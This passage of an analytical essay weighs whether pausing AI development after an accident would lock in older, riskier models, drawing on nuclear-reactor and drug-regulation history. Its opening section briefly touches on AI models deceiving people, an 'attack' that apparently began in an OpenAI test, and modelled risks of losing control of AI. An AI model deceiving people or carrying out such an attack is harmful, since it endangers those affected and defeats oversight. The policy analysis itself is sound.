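One objection to a pause is that researchers may need new models to learn how to make them safe. Amodei thinks pausing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He wrote that studying alignment in them was like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, researchers would have learned little about the models of 2026 by pausing in 2023, and they might learn little about much stronger models by pausing now.

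He answers that current models are good enough to study. He calls them an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI and how it goes wrong, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues also answer people who hope to hand safety research to stronger AI. They say such systems would be more likely to solve the problem, but building them means taking more of the risk the research is supposed to remove.

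Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and in Gan's scenario that rate determines whether the research finishes in time. In the scenario, which uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI takes 18 months to go from being able to automate software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. To meet the scenario's safety limit, researchers must reduce the final model's danger by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. If research is half as productive, the work takes about 34 months, but the leader uses up its advantage over its closest rival after 30.

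Gan also considered a version in which research becomes more productive as models improve, while some early knowledge goes out of date. In that version, the best time to start a 12-month pause is about nine months into the climb. Using the pause for safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points. These numbers come from judgements, so they don't predict what a real pause would do. But they suggest that the need for newer models is a stronger objection to stopping at today's abilities for decades than to a delay of a year or two.

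### Would progress arrive in a jump afterwards?

Factories would keep making AI chips during a pause, and researchers might keep finding better ways to use them. Gan notes that the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If both trends continued through a two-year ban on training, the first new model could be trained with 16 times the computing power, used nine times as efficiently. Effective computing power would then rise 144-fold in one step instead of over several releases, and developers would have fewer chances to learn from smaller failures along the way.

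In Gan's calculations, an early pause can lower the risk of catastrophe even if the lab learns nothing about safety from it. A 12-month pause at the start of the lab's progress to more capable models adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the existing model stays in use for longer. But after the pause the lab has more computing power and moves faster through the later, more dangerous levels, which subtracts 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because by then the model in use is itself dangerous.

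I would not take much comfort from the fall.

The calculation stops when the most capable model arrives, so reaching it sooner counts as an advantage. Gan also assumes that a given advance is equally dangerous at any speed, but acknowledges that catching up quickly could add risk if faster advances are more dangerous.

Supporters of a pause can answer that governments should also limit the speed of development afterward. Scher and colleagues would also monitor chips and restrict research into better algorithms, so that less progress builds up during the pause. These measures reduce the jump when the pause ends, but they make the pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a rival that needs 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of a pause, but less than six after two years, because computing power keeps growing. Cheating presumably becomes more tempting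 as that time shrinks. A pause that legislators passed in a hurry after an accident would probably have no plan for ending.

### Would companies carry on in private?

A ban on releases would keep new models from customers, but companies could still train them and use them for their own research. Such a ban would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in an OpenAI test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

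Partial restrictions on development may also achieve little. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. If a company delayed a new model's main training run by six weeks but continued its other research, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. Keeping each new model out of AI research for its first 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposed in November, would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. Both estimates are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but the difference between them is large.

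Most advocates of a pause would agree with this objection, so they propose to restrict development itself. Sanders's bill would do so, and the treaty would put inspectors in data centres. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and then negotiate an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project's own plan, *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that existing systems could stay in use for products and safety work.

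A ban only on releasing new models would still do some good, because criminals couldn't buy them. But it would leave much of the danger of losing control of AI in place, and customers would stay on older models. So the ban is hard to defend to people who want a pause or to people who worry about lock-in.

### Facts that would decide between the two views

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks that much of the disagreement about slowing AI comes from different expectations of how fast it will improve. If the next models mostly do the same work with fewer errors, they resemble new reactors, and holding them back does harm. The comparison fails if they can carry out attacks that no earlier model could.

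Safety tests on successive generations can show whether misbehaviour is becoming rarer, but someone also has to estimate whether its frequency is falling faster than the possible damage is growing. For rare disasters, it may be impossible to estimate this with any confidence, and the earlier break-even calculation showed that even a small change in their probability can outweigh thousands of everyday failures. It would be easier to find out whether developers can add the latest safeguards to old models. If they can, a pause sacrifices much less safety, although customers still go without any accuracy that greater ability would bring.

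The cause of the accident would provide some of the evidence on whether stopping at today's models would be safer. If investigators traced the accident to a mistake that newer models rarely make, a freeze on new models would keep the models prone to that mistake in use for longer. If they traced it to an ability that earlier models lacked, there would be a good case for withdrawing the model responsible and going back to an older one.

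## Nuclear power: what accidents did to new reactors and old ones

A new reactor makes the same electricity as an old one, so lock-in is easier to check for in nuclear power than in AI. Three accidents matter most. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island lost cooling water and partly melted, though people nearby received on average less radiation than they normally get in two days. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

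Reactor construction slowed in many countries after the first two accidents, and many old reactors kept running. It is much less clear that the slowdown kept the old reactors running, or that they became more dangerous.

### Chernobyl and the slowdown in democracies

The most direct support for lock-in comes from *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary study of Chernobyl's effect on the nuclear industry. It uses International Atomic Energy Agency records for 34 countries with nuclear plants. Fifteen of them counted as democracies in 1985 on a standard political index, and those 15 had 294 of the world's 363 reactors that year.

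Makarin and colleagues compared how fast each country's number of operating reactors grew before and after the accident. In the average democracy, growth fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year, depending on whether they adjusted for national income or each country's existing trend. In the other 19 countries, it fell by at most 0.3 a year.

They think fossil-fuel interests helped cause the difference. American fossil-fuel companies increased their campaign donations by about 40% relative to other firms in the election cycle after the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions began to give many more speeches against nuclear power than their colleagues did. Stavins described a somewhat different kind of lobbying, in which established companies want strict rules for newcomers. Coal companies had no reason to protect old reactors, and would have gained from closing them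 too.

The number of operating reactors flattened too soon after Chernobyl for a drop in new orders alone to explain it, which is a problem for the study. A reactor takes about seven and a half years, on average, from the start of construction to commercial operation, so utilities had already started building most of the reactors due to open in the late 1980s when the accident happened. If the accident had only discouraged new orders, the number of operating reactors would have kept rising until the 1990s. Delays at half-built plants could explain the flattening, and so could closures. Utilities may also have started fewer reactors in the years before the accident, in which case the effect of those earlier decisions is being wrongly attributed to Chernobyl.

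The United States is the clearest example. Its total kept rising after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident because the reactors that opened in the early 1980s already had their construction permits. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout*, a blog post about the study, instead concludes from the study's graphs that the accident had "very little effect on construction", because the total rose until 1986. But the US regulator issued no more permits until 2012, so the total would have stopped rising at some point even without the Chernobyl accident.

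Research has not settled whether nuclear accidents affected how long reactors took to build. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) finds that they did, but an earlier study it reviews found no statistically significant effect from either Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. The 2022 paper also finds no sign that democracies chose designs that take longer to build.

### How the study measured danger

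Qian's earlier abstract for *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023) reported that the slowdown led to "the prolonged use of older and less safe plants". The 2024 version repeats the claim and calls the plants "older and more dangerous".

Makarin and colleagues listed nuclear incidents from 1950 to 2014 that affected safety, damaged property or hurt someone. Most were far smaller than a meltdown. They estimated how the number of incidents depends on a reactor's age and design generation, then predicted the risk of every reactor in the world and compared the average in democracies with the average in other countries. After Chernobyl, reactors in democracies became 3.75 years older relative to those elsewhere, and their predicted risk rose by 0.053, or about a quarter of the average prediction of 0.196.

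However, this is a prediction, and the study does not show that democracies went on to have more accidents. The prediction also leaves out repairs, so a reactor counts as more dangerous each year even if its operator replaces the pumps and the control room. The incident list is also incomplete, because non-democratic governments report fewer of their accidents. This might make newer designs look safer than they are, since some of the newest reactors are in China.

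A much larger set of incidents suggests the opposite, at least for reactors in their first few decades. *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) uses reports from France's 58 reactors between 1997 and 2015. Plant managers can miss or hide small problems, so its main analysis includes only events that are almost impossible to conceal, such as automatic shutdowns.

The effect of age on safety is hard to isolate, because a 30-year-old reactor differs from a 10-year-old one in design as well as age, and industry standards change from year to year. Bizet and colleagues controlled for the year and compared reactors at the same power station, which share a design but opened at different times. They found that safety generally improved over a reactor's life, perhaps because French operators carry out major refurbishments every ten years. They also found signs that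 wear eventually works against this improvement. But the records include very little operation beyond a reactor's thirtieth year, so the study can't be used to predict how safe a reactor will be at 60.

Makarin and colleagues have therefore shown that reactors in democracies grew older than they might have. Whether the extra age made them more dangerous depends on what their operators did to them.

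### Three Mile Island and the missing reactors

Makarin and colleagues extend the earlier trend to estimate that the United States has 173 fewer reactors because of Chernobyl. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) estimate in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that the country has about 200 fewer because of Three Mile Island. The two estimates count largely the same missing reactors, so at least one must be badly wrong.

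Poberejsky and Gex used a method called synthetic control. They built an artificial United States out of a weighted average of other countries, choosing the weights so that its reactor numbers matched the real ones as closely as possible before 1979. The estimated effect of the accident in year $t$ is the difference between the two:

$$\hat{\tau}_t = Y_{US,t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{j,t}$$

Here $Y_{US,t}$ is the number of American reactors, $Y_{j,t}$ is the number in country $j$, and $w_j$ is that country's weight. By 2020, the real United States had 96 reactors and the artificial one had 284.

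This gap is probably too large. Poberejsky and Gex deliberately left out countries that had also cut back, such as Belgium, Spain and Sweden, because the accident might have influenced them. But if those countries stopped for economic reasons, leaving them out means comparing the United States only with countries where building remained attractive. The artificial United States also matches the real one poorly at some points before the accident. In 1970, for example, it had 49 reactors, while the real one had 78.

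The study also claims that the accident stifled invention. It compares patents for "obtaining energy from radioactive sources" with other kinds of nuclear patent, and reports that about 350 are missing. That category covers such things as atomic batteries. Patent offices file reactors and nuclear power plants under two other categories, both of which are in the comparison group, so the figure does not measure lost improvements to reactors. New patents in the atomic battery category fell from about 250 a year to around 30 in 1980, and they also fell in countries that went on building reactors. A fall that sudden might partly reflect a change in how patent offices classified inventions.

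Poberejsky and Gex also estimate that, without the accident, a new reactor would now produce about 4,000 megawatts instead of 1,250. Even if this were right, it wouldn't show that new reactors would be safer, because more powerful reactors aren't necessarily safer.

Their figures on research spending are more convincing. US government spending on nuclear research fell from nearly $6 billion in 1979 to about $0.5 billion in the late 1990s, in 2022 prices. Much of the early fall was in spending on breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. President Carter had turned against these in 1977 because the fuel they make is plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. The accident therefore can't explain the whole decline, but designers of new reactors had much less money to work with.

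### American utilities had already stopped ordering

Utilities were abandoning nuclear projects well before the Three Mile Island accident. By September 1974 they had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

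One reason was that Americans did not need as much electricity as the utilities had expected. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, an earlier essay by Koomey and Hultman, shows that demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s and about 3% a year from the late 1970s. Utilities normally want 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand. They had 35% more in 1975, and between 30% and 41% more for most of the following decade.

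Interest rates also reached about 20% around 1980, which hurt nuclear power more than its competitors because most of a reactor's cost comes before it sells any electricity. Construction costs were already rising quickly. Some utilities had begun building with as little as 10% of the design finished, so they often had to change their plans during construction. A 1978 law also opened the electricity market to independent producers, which made it riskier for a utility to spend billions on one plant.

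Safety rules had become stricter before Three Mile Island too. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, lists "extensive new regulations" among the industry's troubles of the 1970s, along with the oil embargo and high interest rates. It says the accident hardened public opposition and brought closer scrutiny from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

Poberejsky and Gex reply that the accident made things much worse for reactors already under construction. Utilities had cancelled only three half-built reactors before the accident, but cancelled 32 between 1980 and 1984. Of the 94 reactors under construction in 1979, they finished 52 and abandoned 42. This is good evidence that the accident had some effect, although the high interest rates and surplus capacity of those years would also have led utilities to abandon expensive projects.

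Delay alone probably did not make reactors unaffordable. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that taking 18 months longer to license and build a reactor would add about 7% to the cost of its electricity. A longer delay combined with expensive design changes could add much more. By the 1980s, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, described nuclear power as an option "that no electric utility would seriously consider".

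Koomey concludes that the other causes together mattered more than the accident, but acknowledges that nobody can measure each cause's share precisely. The conclusion seems right for new orders, since there were none left for the accident to stop. The accident may still have helped to keep utilities from ordering reactors again when interest rates fell.

### Light-water reactors won before the accidents

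By 1979, the industry had already experienced another kind of lock-in, to light-water reactors, which use ordinary water. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers tried many ways of cooling a reactor and controlling its reaction. Some designs used gas and graphite, and others used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Light-water reactors soon dominated, and they now make up about 90% of the world's nuclear capacity.

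The economist Robin Cowan explained in 1990 how this happened. The US Navy chose light-water reactors early on for its submarines, which gave American manufacturers a head start. The US government then subsidised light-water power plants at home and in Europe. Each new plant gave engineers more experience with the design, so the next customer had more reason to choose it, even if another design might have turned out better with the same investment. The molten salt reactors that Klee mentioned would have faced this disadvantage even without the accident at Three Mile Island.

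The alternatives to light-water reactors may not have been better. Britain and France built gas-cooled graphite reactors and eventually judged them inferior, according to *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. The Chernobyl reactor also used graphite.

### What later designs improved

After the nuclear reaction stops, a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat for days and will melt if nothing removes it. Most older reactors rely on electric pumps to circulate cooling water. At Fukushima Daiichi, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup diesel generators in the basements. Without enough cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted.

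Passive cooling removes heat without pumps or operators. In the AP1000, an American design, water flows down into the reactor from tanks above it, and natural circulation carries the heat away. The heat then passes through the steel shell around the reactor, and more water running down the outside cools the shell. The plant is designed to stay cool for three days without outside power or human help.

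Engineers list possible failures and combine their probabilities to estimate how often a reactor's core would suffer serious damage. Makarin and colleagues quote two sets of these estimates.

| | Older reactors, chance per year | Newer reactors, chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| General comparison | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.7 million to 1 in 33 million |
| Comparison with the AP1000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 60 million |

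The new designs are between 17 and 330 times safer by the first set of figures and 3,000 times safer by the second. These calculations are only as accurate as the list of failures they use. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years combined, and five cores have melted in the three famous accidents. That is one meltdown per 4,000 years of operation, much worse than either estimate for older reactors. The newer designs have not run long enough to check their figures against experience, so a number like 1 in 60 million is not reliable. They are still very probably safer, since they remove the weakness that caused the Fukushima meltdowns.

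### How operators changed the old reactors

Old reactors became safer too, partly because of the accidents. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system signaled the valve to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which uncovered the fuel.

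The NRC then required existing plants to install instruments that show the actual position of such valves. It also required better control-room displays, more reliable backup cooling, improved operator training and proper emergency plans. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes tougher rules and enforcement that lasted until Republicans in Congress began to attack them in the 1990s.

The utilities also set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), nine months after the accident. Its inspectors, many on loan from other plants, regularly visit and grade each site. Company heads learn one another's grades, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. Companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because an accident at one plant would damage the reputation of all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that an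 "AI Three Mile Island" would create the same problem for AI companies. But INPO keeps its detailed reports secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it has improved safety.

American reactors became more reliable, producing about 60% of their maximum output until 1985 and about 90% by 2000. Operators have fewer emergencies to handle at a plant that rarely breaks down, though reliability isn't the same as safety.

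The changes to Chernobyl-type reactors were larger. In this Soviet design, known as the RBMK, the reaction could speed up if the cooling water boiled away, whereas in most light-water reactors it slows down. The control rods also had graphite sections that briefly increased the reaction as the rods went in, so pressing the emergency shutdown button could make an accident worse. After the accident, Soviet engineers changed the fuel, added permanent absorbers to restrain the reaction and redesigned the rods. They also cut the standard emergency shutdown time from about 18 seconds to 12, and added a separate shutdown system that works in about two and a half seconds.

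Reactors of the Chernobyl design still lack the strong containment building that surrounds most Western reactors. The Soviet Union stopped planning new ones after the accident, but the last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000, and several others of the same design are still running in Russia. This dangerous old design stayed in use for decades mainly because the countries that owned the reactors needed the electricity and could not afford to replace them, especially after the Soviet Union collapsed.

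Fukushima showed that cheap protection can matter a great deal, and that an old system may not get it in time. The waves reached as high as 14 metres, while the plant's sea wall was 5.7 metres high. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and faced waves of similar height, but it stood on higher ground behind a taller wall, and its reactors shut down safely. Poberejsky and Gex cite this as evidence that the owners of Fukushima Daiichi could have prevented the disaster. However, nobody had made them do so, and a month before the tsunami, Japan's regulator had approved another ten years of operation for the plant's oldest reactor.

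### From 40 years to 80

The average American reactor was about 44 years old in March 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The original licences lasted 40 years. Congress chose that period for economic and competition reasons, not because engineers expected the reactors to wear out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can extend a licence by 20 years at a time if the owner shows that the plant still meets its requirements.

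Nearly every owner has asked to run its reactors for longer. The Breakthrough Institute's *Stop Calling Nuclear Reactors "Aging"*, an article from a pro-nuclear think tank, counted 88 reactors out of 92 with permission to run for 60 years, and 15 that were seeking permission for 80. The article argues that reactors have improved with age and usually close because of money or politics.

The Three Mile Island accident destroyed Unit 2, but Unit 1 restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019. It closed 15 years before its licence ran out, according to Physics Today. Cheap natural gas had made it hard for nuclear plants to compete. In 2024, Unit 1's owner announced a plan to restart it and sell the electricity to Microsoft.

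Owners in other countries also want to keep their reactors. Twelve of Ukraine's 15 Soviet-era reactors were due to reach the end of their 30-year design lives by 2020, and the government was upgrading them to run longer, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*. France kept building reactors after Three Mile Island and opened its last group around 2000, yet its state utility wants to run its oldest reactors beyond 40 years. This suggests that an American construction ban is not the main reason for keeping old reactors, since France should otherwise have replaced more of its own.

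The explanation is probably Stavins's replacement model, in which owners keep a machine until its upkeep costs more than it earns. Reactors are extremely expensive to build but fairly cheap to run, so a company with a working reactor would rarely want to replace it, even if the government approved a new one.

### The push to license new reactors faster

The United States is now trying to make new reactors easier to build. The NRC has typically taken six or seven years to approve one. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its rules and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep existing reactors running within a year.

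Critics such as Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, think the changes go too far. In April 2026, Straight Arrow News' *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again* reported his objection to a plan that would let some companies leave out the thick containment structure if they could show on paper that the reactor would be safe without it. The NRC was also considering whether to exempt plants from emergency planning for the surrounding area. Lyman added that in some small reactor designs, as at Chernobyl, the reaction can speed up when the coolant boils. The group's *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons* argues that the government is abandoning the standards that made people confident in American reactors.

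Supporters reply that small reactors contain less radioactive material and need less protection. This may be true of some designs, but containment is there for accidents that designers did not expect. At Three Mile Island, it kept almost all of the radioactive material inside. If companies build new reactors without containment, those reactors may be less likely to suffer core damage but more likely to release radiation when they do. Rules that let new products through quickly can end lock-in, but they can also remove the new products' safety advantage.

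### The four tests applied to reactors

The first test is whether restrictions fell harder on new reactors than on old ones, and in several countries they did not. Public fear after an accident does not necessarily favor existing reactors. Italy voted in 1987 to close its existing plants as well as ban new ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Three days after the Fukushima accident began, Germany cancelled the extensions it had given its old reactors. Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors within about a year, and only 12 were running again by February 2024.

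The American rules favoured old reactors in some ways. Since the 1980s, the NRC has generally had to show that a new requirement for an existing plant would make it substantially safer and be worth the cost, unless the change is needed for basic safety. In 2009, the NRC required designers of new reactors to plan for the crash of a large airliner, but it did not hold old reactors to the same standard. Owners still had to make changes at old plants after Three Mile Island, and buy portable pumps and generators after Fukushima.

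The second test, whether new reactors are safer, depends heavily on the date. The first reactor of the newer generation opened in Japan in 1996. Most of the reactors that American utilities cancelled around 1980 belonged to the same generation as those already running. Work on them might still have led to better designs sooner.

The old reactors stayed in use, but they pass the third test for harmful lock-in only if they stayed because of the restrictions. Most American reactors did not reach the end of their original licences until after 2009. Until then, a new reactor would probably have replaced a coal plant or met new demand, rather than replacing an old reactor. After 2009, restrictions might have kept some old reactors running, but the French and Ukrainian examples suggest that most would have kept running anyway.

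As for the fourth test, the United States went 33 years without a new construction permit. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors before this gap began, and it was never a legal ban. The NRC began approving new reactors again in 2012, but withdrawing a restriction does not restore an industry's lost construction skills, and cost was still a serious obstacle. The estimated cost of two AP1000s in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion while they were still under construction, and a project to build two more in South Carolina was abandoned in 2017.

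A rough calculation puts an upper limit on the danger from keeping old American reactors. Suppose 92 reactors run for an extra 20 years, or 1,840 reactor-years in total, and that new ones would otherwise have replaced them all. If each old reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage per year, the expected number of damaged cores is 0.09. At 1 in 100,000, it is 0.02. For new reactors, it would be about 0.001 or less. If each accident killed 4,000 people, the number of eventual deaths that a United Nations-led group projected among those most exposed at Chernobyl, the old reactors would cause up to about 370 expected deaths. Other estimates for Chernobyl are several times higher, and the record of actual meltdowns suggests a higher accident rate, so the true figure could be in the thousands. It could also be close to zero if owners would have kept the same reactors anyway.

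Coal did far more harm than nuclear power. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that about 1.2 million fewer Americans would have died early between 1979 and 2020 if the country had kept building reactors and used them to replace fossil fuels. Makarin and colleagues estimate that 318 million years of life have been lost worldwide since Chernobyl because fewer reactors were built, though they warn readers not to take the number literally. Both figures depend on doubtful estimates of how many reactors went unbuilt, but they would still be large if the true numbers were a tenth as high. After Fukushima, Japan burned more fossil fuel to replace the power from its idle reactors. Poberejsky and Gex cite an estimate that the extra air pollution had caused about 23,000 early deaths by 2017.

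The backlash against nuclear power therefore probably did keep an older and more dangerous technology in use, but that technology was mostly coal.

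## Medicines and medical devices: case histories and studies of approval rules

The FDA has ruled on thousands of medicines and medical devices, while nuclear regulators have considered only a few reactor designs. Researchers can therefore compare what happened before and after the rules for medicines changed. Medicines are also a rare case in which a government went back and held old products to the standard it had just set for new ones.

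### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

In the late 1950s, the German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative. It seemed far safer than phenobarbital, the older drug it competed with, and it relieved morning sickness. In September 1960, the company's American licensee applied to the FDA. Under a 1938 law, an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency intervened. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, refused to approve the drug because the company had little clinical evidence and lacked data on long-term toxicity.

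By autumn 1961, health officials abroad had linked thalidomide to babies born with hands attached directly to their shoulders. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* counts 17 American cases, which occurred because the licensee had distributed the unapproved drug to nearly 20,000 patients.

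In 1960, Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide would have looked like lock-in, because it kept Americans on an old sedative while people in other countries could buy one that seemed safer. Most experts would probably have said, wrongly, that thalidomide passed the second test.

Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which President Kennedy signed in October 1962. Besides showing that a new drug was safe, companies now had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled clinical studies that it worked. They had to show the FDA their animal results and their plans before testing a drug on people, and to report harmful side effects after it went on sale. Automatic approval ended, so companies had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it.

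The main new requirement, proof of effectiveness, had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and the 1938 law had already kept it out of American pharmacies. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its prices. Thalidomide gave his bill the support it needed, though Congress dropped the price controls. The content of a law passed after an AI accident might likewise depend more on which bills legislators have already drafted than on what caused the accident.

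### How much the law reduced the number of new drugs

From 1951 to 1962, American companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities a year, meaning drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970, the average was only 16. In his 1973 study *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the 1962 law for the whole fall.

Peltzman estimated how the number of new drugs varied with demand between 1948 and 1962, using measures of demand such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He used this relationship to predict how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law, and attributed the entire shortfall from that prediction to the law. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he concluded that consumers lost substantially more from the slowdown than they gained from the law.

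Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that other things had changed at the same time. Companies might have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Scientists had also developed better and more expensive safety tests, which companies might have adopted anyway to avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide had also frightened people. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

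Lebergott's point applies to AI too. If an accident makes hospitals afraid of new models, they may keep using their old ones even without a ban, and lifting a ban won't immediately change their minds.

To separate the law's effect from these other influences, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain. British companies faced the same scientific problems, and thalidomide had harmed many British children. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. For each country, the researchers divided the number of new drugs its industry discovered and introduced by what the industry had spent on research about five years earlier. The table gives the results as an index, with 1966–70 set to 100.

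| New drugs per unit of research spending | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If the British fall reflects every cause other than the American law, that law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. After 1970, productivity fell faster in Britain than in the United States, as one would expect if Britain's own new law had a similar effect.

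Grabowski and colleagues made the same comparison more carefully with a regression:

$$\log\frac{N_t}{E_t} = a_0 + a_1 D_t + \text{time trend}$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of new drugs in year $t$, $E_t$ is the earlier research spending, and $D_t$ is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards. The calculation sets the trend after 1960 equal to Britain's. The estimate of $a_1$ was −0.85, which means the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by $e^{0.85}$, or 2.3. Other versions of the calculation gave factors as low as 1.8. The law therefore explained more than a third, but not all, of the total rise in costs.

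This study is better than Peltzman's, but it has only two years of British data from before 1962, so its estimate could be far off if those years were unusual. The researchers also note that stricter rules in both countries probably reduced British productivity too, so the comparison may understate the effect of the American law.

Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies, which could better bear the higher costs and risks.

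### The drug lag

Before 1962, companies usually launched American drug discoveries at home before selling them in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues found that after 1962 a growing share reached Britain first or only Britain. In their admittedly crude data, the FDA's average approval time for a new drug rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Critics such as the pharmacologist William Wardell called the resulting delay for American patients the "drug lag".

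Beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, show why people argued about the approval lag for so long. British doctors were prescribing propranolol for high blood pressure in the 1960s, but the FDA did not approve it for that purpose until 1976. Until then, many Americans had to take older medicines with worse side effects. However, British doctors also prescribed a related drug, practolol, which damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens before its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s. The FDA had never approved practolol, so the lag protected Americans from it.

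A fair count of the effects of slow drug approval has to include both the patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug and those whom the delay protected from a harmful one. Either group is easy to leave out, because the patients in the first are hard to identify, as Huber observed, and the same is true of the second.

The lag eventually shrank, but the requirement to prove effectiveness is still in force more than 60 years after Congress passed it. Much of the delay came from a shortage of staff. From 1992, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency committed itself to deadlines.

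### Reviewing the drugs already on sale

Congress passed the 1938 drug law after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people, yet the law exempted drugs already on the market. In 1962, Congress told the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked, though grandfathering them would have been easier. About 4,000 of these drugs were still on sale.

The agency gave the first stage to the National Academy of Sciences in 1966. Thirty panels of six experts took three years to assess about 3,400 products, which had 16,000 approved uses between them. They found only 12% of the products effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA then had to turn these opinions into legal decisions, which took much longer because companies could ask for hearings and go to court. By 1984, it had finished 98% of the programme.

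The FDA found about 2,225 of the 3,400 products effective for at least one use, according to answers it gave Congress in 2016, which are reproduced in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016). Companies had to stop selling the other nearly 1,200 products, about a third of the total. The decisions also covered copies and closely related products, and the FDA estimated there were five of these for every product it had reviewed.

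These results are hard to reconcile with Peltzman's work. Using expert ratings, he found that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after the law, so he thought the law had stopped useful drugs as well as ineffective ones. The results may differ partly because he looked at new chemical entities, whereas the FDA also reviewed many combinations and new versions of existing ingredients. But if so many of the drugs on sale were ineffective, he probably underestimated how much patients gained from the law.

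The review is the best evidence in medicine that a backlash doesn't have to protect old products. Without it, the new law would have made it harder for effective drugs to replace about 1,200 products that had no good evidence that they worked.

The last few cases have been very slow. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision in May 2026 on pills that combine oestrogen with a male hormone, in a case the agency opened in the 1970s. Five entries were still open after that, including one for Donnatal, a stomach medicine that contains phenobarbital, the sedative that thalidomide seemed to improve on. Companies can keep selling a drug until its case ends, so they have little reason to hurry. In February 2016, the open cases covered nearly 250 product listings, about 200 of them for products without full approval.

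An AI law could make the same mistake. If developers had to prove that existing models were safe, but could keep offering them until a regulator had ruled, a two-year review would make little difference to a model they planned to retire in 18 months. The review would matter much more during a freeze, when they might not retire the model.

### The old drugs that escaped

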